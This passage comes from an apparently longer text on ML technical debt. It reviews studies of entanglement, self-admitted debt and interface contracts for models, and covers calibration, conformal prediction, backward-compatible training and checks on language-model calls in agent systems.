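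Some respondents found that modules help. In systems with several models, they used a conventional layered design to make errors easier to trace, much as Drexler would advise. Several teams also tested combinations of changes before release, which would catch some interactions that separate tests miss.

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) found that 92% of the 53 AI practitioners they interviewed had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes growing harm later on. This is the highest figure in any of these studies, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Data cascades are unrelated to the correction cascades that engineers build by stacking models. The interviews took place in 2020 with people who built AI for uses such as cancer detection, landslide warnings and suicide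 prevention. Of the 53, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa.

One team trained an eye-disease detection model on clean images, and it failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. The harm in such cases tended to appear long after the mistake that caused it and with few warning signs, which reduces analysability. But the 92% does not measure entanglement. The eye model failed because its training images differed from the real ones, not because someone had changed another component. The interviewers also asked everyone about the upstream and downstream effects of data, so the complaints were prompted. Sambasivan and colleagues thought that teams could have avoided most of the cascades by taking more care with data.

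Owners of entangled models need to talk to each other, which many teams find hard. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations, only six of which were large technology companies. Data scientists and software engineers had most trouble agreeing on requirements, on the quality and quantity of training data, and on how to fit the model into the product. At one organisation, a small team used a quality-control model that four data scientists at another company had built and ran for it. Parnas hoped that good modules would let groups work with little contact, but a team in that position has little contact even if its modules are bad. If the model's owners change it, the two companies have to work out the consequences through a fairly formal relationship.

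For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who kept models running in fields such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. They concluded that success depends on velocity (trying ideas quickly), validation (catching bad changes early) and versioning (keeping old models and data to go back to). The later version of the study takes its title from a quotation, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). That fits the evidence from Booking.com, where a model's score on past data was a poor guide to its effect on sales. The researchers wanted to learn what monitoring and debugging tools to build, which probably steered the interviews towards problems that tools could solve.

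By the 16th interview, Shankar and colleagues were mostly hearing themes they had heard before. This suggests that they had found the main kinds of trouble, but 18 people are too few to estimate how common each kind is. If five of the 18 had mentioned entanglement, the share among all such engineers could be anywhere from about 10% to 53%, even if the researchers had picked the 18 at random. Recent interview studies are no larger. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) reports interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe about the changes they make when turning a prototype into a product.

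*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the best available answer to how often entanglement comes up. It combines 50 studies based on interviews or surveys. The 43 that report sample sizes total 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, though some people may have taken part in more than one study.

| Challenge | Studies reporting it, out of 50 |
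|---|---|
| Models are hard to test and debug without specifications | 19 |
| Data quality is hard to ensure | 17 |
| Monitoring and planning for change come too late | 15 |
| Hidden dependencies and entanglement complicate the design | 11 |
| Teams neglect tests of model interactions, pipelines and whole systems | 8 |

Entanglement appears in at most 22% of the studies, because that row also covers glue code, configuration and the handling of large volumes of data. Nahar and colleagues warn against concluding from a low count that a problem is rare. The studies covered different questions, and a problem can exist even if a study does not mention it.

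Nahar and colleagues base one finding on six of the 11 studies and describe it with the phrases "pipeline jungles" and "change anything changes everything". Both phrases are Google's, and Nahar and colleagues say that the 2015 paper inspired much of the research in this field. Some of the engineers, or the researchers who interviewed them, had evidently picked up its vocabulary. Their reports are still evidence, since people seldom adopt a phrase for a problem they don't have, but they are not 11 independent discoveries.

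### Debt that programmers admit

Programmers often leave notes in their code such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call these notes self-admitted technical debt. They have an advantage over interviews because programmers write them unprompted while doing the work. Anyone can collect them from public repositories.

Shany, Sridhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks*, summarise the two main studies of technical debt that developers of machine-learning projects admit in code comments. OBrien and colleagues (2022) collected 68,820 such comments from 2,641 repositories and sorted the debts into 23 types, of which data dependencies were the most common. Bhatia and colleagues found that comments in machine-learning projects were twice as likely to admit debt as those in other projects.

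In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) repeated the second study and added projects built on or for language models. They took 159 repositories of each kind, used a program to find comments that admit debt, and tracked each comment through its project's history.

| | Language-model projects | Other machine-learning projects | Ordinary software |
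|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time before a project's first admission | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median time an admission stays | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Admissions that developers later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| First admission in a file, later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Developers still admit debt more often in machine-learning projects than in ordinary ones, but 1.27 times as often instead of twice. Even that difference is uncertain. Selvanayagam and colleagues read 377 of the comments that the program had picked out in language-model projects and found that 44% did not admit debt, which would lower the estimated rate from 3.95% to about 2.2%. They did not check the program's accuracy on the other two groups. If it was wrong about 32% of the comments it picked out in ordinary projects, the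 corrected rates for ordinary and language-model projects would be the same.

The timings also need careful interpretation. The language-model projects date from after November 2022, so developers have had little time to repay much of their debt. Selvanayagam and colleagues also report that a typical file in these projects went 1,144 days before its first admission of debt. That is longer than the three years from November 2022 to the end of their data collection in early November 2025, so either some of the project histories are older than they supposed or the calculation is wrong. For machine-learning projects, the same measure rose from 10 days in the earlier study to 441 days in theirs, which they attribute to the deletion of experimental files as the projects matured.

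Their most striking claim is that the first debt in a file is almost permanent. If developers removed about half of all comments admitting debt but only 4% of the first in each file, they must have removed more than 80% of the later ones. Early shortcuts may well be harder to undo because other code comes to depend on them, but such a sharp difference may partly reflect how the program matched comments to files.

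After discarding false alarms and notes too vague to classify, Selvanayagam and colleagues had 143 comments to sort by type. They proposed three new types. In 16 comments, programmers were waiting for somebody else to update a library ("TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated"). In nine, they were working around something missing from a model or its tools, such as an official tokenizer for Claude 3. In seven, they had put off optimizing the code for particular hardware. In the first two types, programmers could not finish their own component until somebody else changed another. But this dependence is easy to see, and the programmer has written down what would end it.

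None of the types is entanglement between models, which is unsurprising because programmers write TODOs beside lines of code that they know need attention. When the shop's ranking model learned to double the click model's faulty predictions, the doubling was in the weights, not in any line of code, and neither team knew about it. Comments reveal only debt that somebody has noticed, so the lack of comments about entanglement is very weak evidence that it is rare.

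The same limit affects debt in prompts. According to Selvanayagam and colleagues, a 2025 study by Aljohani and Do found that the main source of debt specific to language models was prompt design, not code structure. An instruction that a newer model no longer needs, like the shop's "explain every step", is part of the program's text rather than a comment, so the count would include it only if somebody had left a note beside it.

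Of the comments about technical debt that Selvanayagam and colleagues could assign to a stage of development, 30% concerned deploying and monitoring models and 23% concerned the first, most expensive stage of training. Only 8% concerned evaluation, and 4% concerned alignment, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. The researchers suggest that evaluation and alignment scripts gather less debt because programmers can change them independently. That would support building in modules, but the projects may also have less code for those stages, and the percentages are not adjusted for the amount of code.

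### Four papers out of 60

*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on debt in AI systems and sorts the debt into 31 types. It lists entanglement at a frequency of 6.67%, compared with 45% for data debt, 30% for glue code, 28% for inadequate testing, 15% for hidden feedback loops and 10% for undeclared consumers.

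The percentages are shares of the 60 papers in the review, so they don't measure how common entanglement is in machine-learning systems. Four of the papers mentioned entanglement, including the 2015 Google paper.

Tukur and colleagues' selection method kept the number low. They searched for abstracts that combined a term for AI with a term such as "technical debt", "anti-patterns" or "smell" (a programmer's word for signs of bad design), and kept only papers that explicitly discussed debt. Much of the research on entanglement uses other terms. Wu and colleagues wrote about self-defeating improvements, and Srivastava and colleagues about backward compatibility, so work like theirs would probably not have qualified. The search did find studies of code comments, but these are a poor way to detect entanglement.

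The types also overlap. Tukur and colleagues define a correction cascade as a fix in one place that causes defects elsewhere. In their example, a team adjusts the cut-off of a model that predicts which customers will leave, and this disrupts the marketing system that uses the model. That is much closer to entanglement than to the stacks of models that Sculley and colleagues meant by the term. Tukur and colleagues' example of entanglement is a single script that produces the features for several models. Programmers could split up that script. According to their lists of sources, nine of the 60 papers discuss at least one of entanglement, correction cascades, undeclared consumers and eroded boundaries. Including hidden feedback loops raises the total to 14, or 23%.

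The 6.67% therefore shows that researchers who write about debt seldom study entanglement under that name. It is not evidence that entanglement harms working systems either often or rarely.

A sequel by the same group, *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), considers what each of the 31 types might become in systems of AI agents that plan, use tools and keep memories. Its predictions include corrupted memories, fragile coordination and failures that spread from one agent to the next. They come from reasoning about the earlier categories, without a count of debts in any agent system, so they are a list of things to look for. The paper also exaggerates the contrast with older systems by describing their components as relatively isolated, although Google's engineers had complained in 2015 that theirs were not.

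Shany and colleagues plan to collect developers' admissions of technical debt from code comments in five frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and AutoGen. They expect the most common types to be design, configuration and data dependencies. Because they are relying on comments, they will probably learn more about the code that connects agents than about how the agents affect one another's behaviour.

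### Repaying debt by rewriting

Removing shortcuts from code became much easier while researchers were counting them. Engineers now use AI agents to rewrite large programs in days or months, sometimes in a different programming language.

This changes the calculation in Fowler's example, where tidying the program takes five days and saves two on every new feature. If agents cut the five days to one, tidying saves time overall by the first feature instead of the third. Much of the debt described in the 2015 paper is of this kind, including glue code, dead branches and the scripts in a pipeline jungle. Agents could also find some of the undeclared consumers by searching a company's code for programs that read a model's predictions.

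Translating a program from one language to another is a good job for agents, partly because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same inputs and look for differences. This method does not remove debt in a model's behaviour. Suppose agents rewrite the code of the shop's click model while its predictions are still half what they should be. If the new version matches the old one, the code will be tidier but the predictions will still be half what they should be. If the agents correct the predictions, the ranking model must be retrained because it depends on the error. The agents can retrain it, but they need to know about that dependency, which the old code does not show.

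Even then, the shop has to test whether the new combination sells more, and writing the code faster does not shorten the test. Suppose 50 of every thousand visits lead to an order and the team hopes for 51. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 760,000 visits to each version to reliably detect the difference, which takes about six weeks at a million visits a month. If agents produce a new version every day, the shop can test several at once, but each gets fewer visitors and the trials can interfere with one another. If the team releases the changes together instead, it would have difficulty working out which one did any harm, as OpenAI did with its April update.

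## Interface contracts for components without specifications

Practitioners often complain that models are hard to test and debug without specifications. A team can write a partial substitute called an interface contract, which states what a component's owners promise its users and what they require of its inputs. Some clauses let engineers replace a model without requiring changes from its users, at least for a while. Others only warn of problems earlier.

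### Why accuracy is not a specification

One wrong tax return means the tax program has a bug, but the owners of a machine-learning model expect some wrong answers. Kästner and colleagues note that owners might be happy with 30% accuracy on a hard problem and unimpressed by 99% on another, so owners judge how well a model fits its purpose, not whether it is correct.

Models' fit to their test data does not combine the way correctness does. Suppose two models work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time on its own test, and the system needs both to be right. The system would then be right between 90% of the time, if the models fail on different cases, and 95%, if they fail on the same ones. Its actual accuracy can fall outside this range because the downstream model's 95% was measured on test inputs, and it now receives the upstream model's mistakes, some of which it may have learned to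 correct.

Without a specification, it is unclear who is to blame for an error. If the shop's fraud filter wrongly flags an honest click, the filter's owners can reply that they never promised to classify every click correctly. Wu and colleagues also attribute entanglement to the lack of an explicit specification.

Kästner and colleagues counter their own argument by saying that ordinary software has the same problem in a milder form. In the 1990s, telephone companies offered call forwarding and call waiting. Each feature worked alone, but when a line was busy, both tried to handle the next call. In a house with automatic heating, a ceiling fan and motorised windows, the fan can push warm air out of a window that another device has opened. They quote the software researcher Michael Jackson as saying that "the physical world has no compositionality." To specify fully how the heater affects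 the room, an engineer would need the floor plan and the physics of air.

Engineers still divide such systems into parts because nobody can keep the whole in mind, and Kästner and colleagues write that this mostly works. They give examples, such as browser add-ons, but don't count failures. They also concede that learning methods don't have the same limits as people. A team that finds a boundary inconvenient can train one large model instead, so it has less reason to keep the boundary.

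Isolation and default rules help when nobody can foresee an interaction. Android phones keep apps out of one another's files and let them communicate only through set channels. In a car, the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map may each suggest a speed, and the designers can make the car always choose the lowest. That rule stays safe if a team replaces any of the three, although one faulty component can slow the car to a crawl. A learned rule for combining the suggestions might make the car drive better, but it would adapt to the components' particular mistakes, so replacing one could again cause problems nobody foresaw.

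### A contract for the fraud filter

A promise about rates can be a proper specification. Stoica and colleagues point out that a queue with random arrivals has an exact mathematical description, and that engineers can use statistics to test a real queue against it. The shop could write a similar contract for its fraud filter, which scores every click from 0 (surely honest) to 1 (surely fraudulent) and counts scores above 0.5 as fraud.

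| Clause | What the owners promise | When the promise lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The filter works on clicks with a time, a product number and a device type (web, mobile web or app) | The shop adds another type of device |
| Form of output | Every click gets a number from 0 to 1 | The program crashes or the format changes |
| Average accuracy | At least 94% right on 10,000 freshly labelled clicks | The mix of clicks changes |
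| Slices | No device type loses more than 2 points in an update | The losses fall on a group that nobody listed |
| Fixed cases | A list of 200 test cases always passes | A new kind of case appears |
| Calibration | Of the clicks scored around 0.2, about 20% are fraudulent | Fraudsters change their methods |
| Versions | The old version runs for 30 days after each release | The 30 days end, or the old version's inputs change |
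| Access | Only registered programs can read the scores | A registered program passes them on |

Software can check the contract's clauses on inputs and form. Engineers write a schema that lists the features each record must have, with their types, permitted values and ranges, and a program checks every new batch of data against it. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that errors in the data can cancel any gain from better training, so a team should treat its data with as much care as its algorithms.

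Xin and colleagues found in Google's pipeline logs that the company devoted heavy resources to such checks, which is good evidence that its engineers thought them worthwhile. The logs do not measure how much harm the checks prevented.

Checks on the form of data make a system more analysable, because a missing feature or a misspelt device type points to its source. They do little for separability. When a fault halved the click model's predictions, every prediction was still between 0 and 1, so a range check would have passed them. If the schema also limits how far a daily average may move, an alarm will sound on the day somebody repairs the fault. That would at least prompt the ranking team to retrain, but they couldn't tell from the alarm whether the signal had been repaired or had broken. Tight limits also produce false alarms, and if each of 1,000 features raises one every 1,000 days,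 the team has to investigate about one a day.

The slice clause protects users from an update that leaves the average alone. Suppose the owners release a new version and test both versions on the same 10,000 clicks:

| Device | Clicks tested | Old version's errors | New version's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 7,000 | 350 | 210 |
| Mobile web | 2,000 | 100 | 90 |
| App | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |

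Both versions are right 95% of the time overall, but accuracy on app clicks has fallen from 95% to 80%. Phones with a poor signal send their clicks in bursts, which the new version misclassifies as automated. The website's click model gets slightly cleaner data. A separate model that chooses products for the app now trains without a fifth of the genuine app clicks, so it ranks the products that people with a poor signal like to buy too low. The update meets the clauses on form and average accuracy, but it violates the slice clause and is blocked. The owners can release the new version for web clicks and keep the old one for the app until they have fixed the fault.

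The two-point margin has to allow for chance. If another update leaves app accuracy unchanged, but each version gets 30 of the 1,000 clicks wrong that the other gets right, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. An equally good version will therefore fail the clause about once in 200 updates. With 20 slices of this size, nearly one harmless update in ten will fail on at least one slice. Tools can automate the routine part of this work. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) adapts continuous integration, the practice of testing software automatically after every change, to learned models.

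A slice clause for distant objects would also have caught the depth model that made car detection worse, but to write it in advance, someone would have had to know that the detectors mostly dealt with distant cars.

No clause about one component can catch every improvement that harms the system. The spam filter whose improvement made the vote worse could have passed any slice clause, because the harm came from the overlap between its errors and another filter's. With slice clauses, a team can therefore correct a component independently only with respect to the losses someone thought to list. The list should cover more than ordinary accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) separately counts cases where an update makes a model easier to fool with altered inputs, a weakness that fraudsters would soon find.

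The list of fixed cases is a behavioural test suite. Some cases are inputs with a known answer, such as the fake company names that the receipt reader stopped recognising. Others specify a relation between outputs, which engineers can do even when nobody knows the right output. The shop doesn't know whether 0.27 is the right score for a click, but it can require that the score not depend on the visitor's first name, and that 50 clicks a second never look less suspicious than one. Kästner and colleagues suggest keeping such tests with each component and running them inside the assembled system. A test that the weather add-on still works would then fail once somebody installed the smiley add-on that breaks it.

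### Scores that keep their meaning

Calibration lets a user write a rule that outlives the model behind it. Suppose sellers pay the shop for clicks on promoted products, and a billing program waives the charge for clicks that are probably fraudulent. Waiving the charge for an honest click loses the shop 20 cents, and charging for a fraudulent one costs 80 cents in complaints. If p is the probability of fraud, the program should waive the charge when

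0.80 × p > 0.20 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above 0.2. That cut-off depends only on the costs. If the scores are calibrated before and after an update, nobody has to change it, whereas the shop's hand-set cut-off for reminder emails went wrong as soon as the click model changed. Calibration thus restores separability for users who treat a score as a probability, such as the auction in Google's advertising system.

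A contract that only requires a click-fraud filter's scores to be calibrated is weak. If 10% of clicks are fraudulent, a filter that scores every click 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but the billing program never waives a charge. Scores can also be calibrated across all clicks but wrong for app clicks. The contract therefore also needs to require accuracy, and calibration within each slice of clicks.

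Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a guarantee that holds whatever the model. The filter returns a set of possible labels instead of a score, and the owners promise that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, say 95%. They set it up in three steps:

1. They take 999 recent clicks with known labels that the filter did not train on, and give each a strangeness value of 1 minus the probability that the filter assigned to the true label.
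2. They sort the values and find the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For each new click, the filter returns every label whose strangeness would be at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

A click with a 0.2 probability of fraud gets the prediction set "honest". One with a 0.4 probability gets "honest or fraudulent", and a person can review it.

If the new click comes from the same population as the 999, its strangeness is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of landing among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the true label, regardless of how good the model is.

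After updating the model, the owners can repeat the three steps and promise the same coverage rate. The workload may still grow, because a worse filter returns both labels more often. If that happens for 12% of a million clicks instead of 2%, the shop has to check 120,000 clicks by hand instead of 20,000. A careful user would therefore ask for the contract to cover the size of the label sets too.

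The 95% is also an average. If a tenth of the clicks come from the app, the sets could contain the truth for 80% of app clicks and 96.7% of the rest. Owners can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each device, using labelled clicks from that device. A change in the population is harder to fix. Fraudsters respond to the filter, so next month's clicks may not resemble the 999. If they don't, the guarantee no longer holds, and owners can't detect this until somebody labels new clicks.

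### Old versions, registered users and unwritten promises

A contract clause on versions lets users of a component switch to a new version when they are ready. The app team can run the old and new filters side by side and retrain before it moves, which separates the two teams' schedules. Versioning also helps with analysis, since any difference between two models running on the same clicks must come from the models.

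Frequent releases increase the resources needed to honor the clause. If a new version goes out every 40 hours, as in Google's pipelines, a promise to keep each version for 30 days after its replacement leaves about 18 old versions running at once. The owners can release less often or promise a shorter overlap. A frozen model still takes live inputs, so its scores drift if one of its upstream signals changes.

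Requiring every program to register before it can read the scores turns undeclared consumers into declared ones, much as Google's private build files did for ordinary code. This does not reduce entanglement directly, but it gives the owners a list of users, so they know whose slices to include and whom to warn. The clause fails if a registered program writes the scores to a shared log, where others can use them without registering.

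Even registered users come to rely on behaviour that the contract doesn't mention. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright of Google. With enough users, every observable behaviour of a system will have somebody depending on it, regardless of the contract. Users rarely read contracts closely, and they have no reason to when their program works. If each of 300 users independently has a 1% chance of relying on a particular quirk, the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

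The problem is worse when another model uses the component's output, because training picks up anything in the data that helps prediction. Suppose the old filter gives a score of exactly 0.5 to any click whose device type is missing, and nobody has documented this. Such clicks come mostly from old browsers, whose owners seldom buy anything, so the click model learns to mark down anyone with a score of exactly 0.5. A new filter that properly estimates scores for those clicks meets every clause of the contract better than the old one did, but the click model gets worse because it can no longer identify them by their score. Retraining won't fix this unless the team adds device type as a feature.

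The owners could publish less information, for example by rounding every score to the nearest tenth or giving only "keep" or "drop". Users can't depend on details they never receive, as Drexler argued about information in general. But rounding also removes useful information and may raise what Wu and colleagues call the upstream error.

### Training a new model to agree with the old one

Owners can instead try to make the new model behave like the old one wherever the old one was right. This also partly protects users' unwritten dependencies, because the new model keeps behavior that nobody listed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) added a training penalty that grows with the distance between the new model's outputs and the old one's. The penalty was six times as heavy on training images that the old model had classified correctly, so training pushed the new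 model less toward copying the old one's mistakes.

They first trained the same image classifier twice. Without the penalty, the second copy was wrong on 6.44% of the test images where the first had been right. With it, that figure fell by nearly two-thirds, to 2.35%, while the overall error rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

The penalty reduces accuracy more when the new model offers a larger improvement. Moving to a larger network cut the error from 30.24% to 25.85% without the penalty and to 26.53% with it, so the penalty lost about 15% of the improvement while reducing new mistakes from 4.89% to 2.92%. When the new network was larger and also had more training data, the penalty reduced new mistakes from 3.56% to 2.44% but left the error at 27.90% instead of 23.81%. That is about four extra errors per hundred images to avoid about one new mistake. Few users would want that trade-off, and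 in that case giving extra weight to images the old model had got right worked better on balance, lowering new mistakes to 3.12% and the error to 23.30%.

Yan and colleagues' penalty helped least when the update added categories, where new mistakes fell only from 8.05% to 7.07%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* presents a method that does better on this kind of update. During training it adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories, then removes it afterwards, which forces the model to learn the old categories by a wider margin. The model also learns from the old version and from a new one trained without constraints. On a large set of photographs, the share of images that went from right to wrong fell from 9.15% to 6.09%. The method requires an extra training run, but the overall error was about the same, at 32.76% against 32.88%.

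Compatibility matters even more for models that turn pictures or documents into vectors, because a search system compares new vectors with stored ones, as Paul and Nandy's broken retriever did. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured the problem on face recognition. They trained an old model on half of a collection of celebrity photographs and a new one on all of it. To make the new model compatible, they required its vectors to work with the old model's final layer, which they kept fixed.

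| Model for new photographs | Model for stored photographs | Matching two photographs | Searching a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 77.86% | 59.34% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New, trained for compatibility | Old | 80.25% | 67.23% |
| New, trained for compatibility | The same new model | 85.36% | 73.86% |
| New, trained independently | The same new model | 86.96% | 76.88% |

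When two models are trained independently, comparing new photographs processed by one with vectors stored by the other gives an accuracy of zero. With compatible training, a company can start using the new model for new photographs immediately and beat the old system. Before recomputing any stored vectors, it gets about a quarter of the possible gain in matching and 45% of the possible gain in search. Once it has recomputed them all, the compatible model is less accurate than an independently trained one by 1.6 points in matching and 3.0 in search.

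The method failed in two of Shen and colleagues' trials, once after a large change in the training objective and once when the new model could output only non-negative numbers. Later researchers think some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) notes that such methods give up some ability to tell things apart to match imperfect old vectors, and *BT²* (2022) warns that the new model may be unable to reach its full accuracy while staying fully compatible. A compromise is to convert the old vectors with a learned transformation and recompute them gradually. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) first recomputes the converted vectors farthest from their class average, where recomputing should help most.

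### Assumptions and guarantees

A contract can also link components, so that what one team guarantees is what the next team assumes. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the formal version. A contract consists of a set of variables, an assumption A about the component's surroundings and a guarantee G. A component M meets the contract if

behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ (not A),

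so everything it can do either satisfies the guarantee or happens when the assumption is false. The contract is consistent if some component could meet it, and compatible if some surroundings could satisfy its assumption.

Engineers can reason with such contracts in the example of the car with two cameras, which estimated distance as 400 divided by the disparity. Suppose the planner is ordinary code, and its engineers have proved that it brakes in time if distance estimates are never more than 5 metres too high. The depth team guarantees that disparities are accurate to within one pixel. With a one-pixel error, the estimate for a car 40 metres away could be as high as 44.4 metres, which is acceptable. At 50 metres the true disparity is 8 pixels and the estimate could reach 57.1 metres, which is too high. The depth team's guarantee therefore satisfies the planner's assumption only up to about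 42 metres. If the team tightens its guarantee to half a pixel, that limit rises to about 61 metres.

The engineers have found this without running the two components together, and they can replace the depth model with any other that meets the guarantee. After a crash in a simulator, which records true distances, they can check whether the disparity was correct to within a pixel. If it was, and the car was within 42 metres, the planner is at fault.

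Nobody can guarantee that a learned depth model will stay within a pixel on every picture, because nobody can test or reason through them all. Its owners can only measure how often it does. If it stays within a pixel on all 3,000 independent test pictures, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 similar pictures. At 30 pictures a second, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean nearly two failures a minute. The planner would therefore have to combine several pictures before acting, but this helps less when consecutive pictures share the same error, as they tend to.

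Failure rates are simple to combine. If the depth model breaks its guarantee on at most 0.1% of pictures and a learned detector breaks its own on at most 0.2%, the pair fails on at most 0.3%, however their errors overlap. But the detector's 0.2% holds only for the kind of input on which its owners measured it. A new depth model can stay within one pixel and still make errors of a different shape, so the detector's failure rate has to be measured again. A proof about ordinary code covers every input that satisfies the assumption, so assumptions and guarantees work best where a learned component feeds ordinary code.

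### Contracts around language models

Stoica and colleagues ask for the same discipline in systems built from language models. They distinguish a statement specification, which describes the task, from a solution specification, which tells a user how to check the result. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" is ambiguous because there is a Venice in California and a Paris in Texas, but the user can fix that by adding a few words. "What is the longest river in the world?" is clear, but a person who has to ask can't tell whether the answer is right.

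Stoica and colleagues write that specifications make a system's parts easier to verify, debug, combine and reuse, and allow the system to act without human supervision. Several existing tools provide part of a specification. Structured outputs, a feature of many language models, force an answer into a set format, but Stoica and colleagues note that this mostly constrains the syntax, not the meaning. Ordinary rules can cover some of the meaning. For example, when a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a recent Chevrolet for $1, a minimum price in the surrounding program would have prevented the agreement.

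Later work has turned the idea into contracts for individual agents. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), each agent's contract names the documents it must receive and those it must produce, such as a review log from the agent that checks code. This is closer to an interface than to a specification, because an agent can produce the required log and still get its contents wrong. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) adds conditions on the content of inputs and outputs, and has the model try again when it violates a condition. Two agents that satisfy the same contracts are equivalent only with respect to those contracts, and may still differ in how often they succeed and what they cost. An engineer who swaps one for the other can therefore rely only on the conditions in the contracts.

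*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of this programmers do in practice, using 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. For each, one AI agent described what the call had to achieve, and another derived the necessary conditions from that description without seeing the code. Other agents extracted the conditions that the code enforced and compared the two lists. Three of the researchers checked the work.

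Programmers had put checks both before and after the call in 82% of cases. But 63% of the necessary conditions were not fully met, and only 5.3% of the calls met all of theirs. The programs mostly checked the form of a reply, such as whether it could be read, and much less often whether its content was acceptable. Of the conditions that programmers wrote into the request, 67% were instructions that no code enforced, including 268 that code could have checked. For example, the system TradingAgents asks for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but checks only that the reply contains a request to use a tool.

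The 5.3% is a strict measure. The typical task had four conditions, and if each were met 90% of the time independently, only 66% of tasks would meet all four. In most of the gaps, the code enforced the condition in some situations but not others. The conditions are also judgements about what each call needs, and another group might have required fewer. But the main finding, that programmers often check a reply but seldom check its meaning, does not depend on the exact list.

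Some of the gaps would change a system's behaviour if its model were replaced. STORM, a system that writes articles, asks a language model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The program rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". If the team switched to a newer model that judged topics better but answered "no" in lower case, every inappropriate topic would get through, even though the code was unchanged and the model had judged the topics correctly. Approving only replies that begin with "Yes" would prevent this. A model that answered "yes" in lower case would then block every topic, but users would soon complain.
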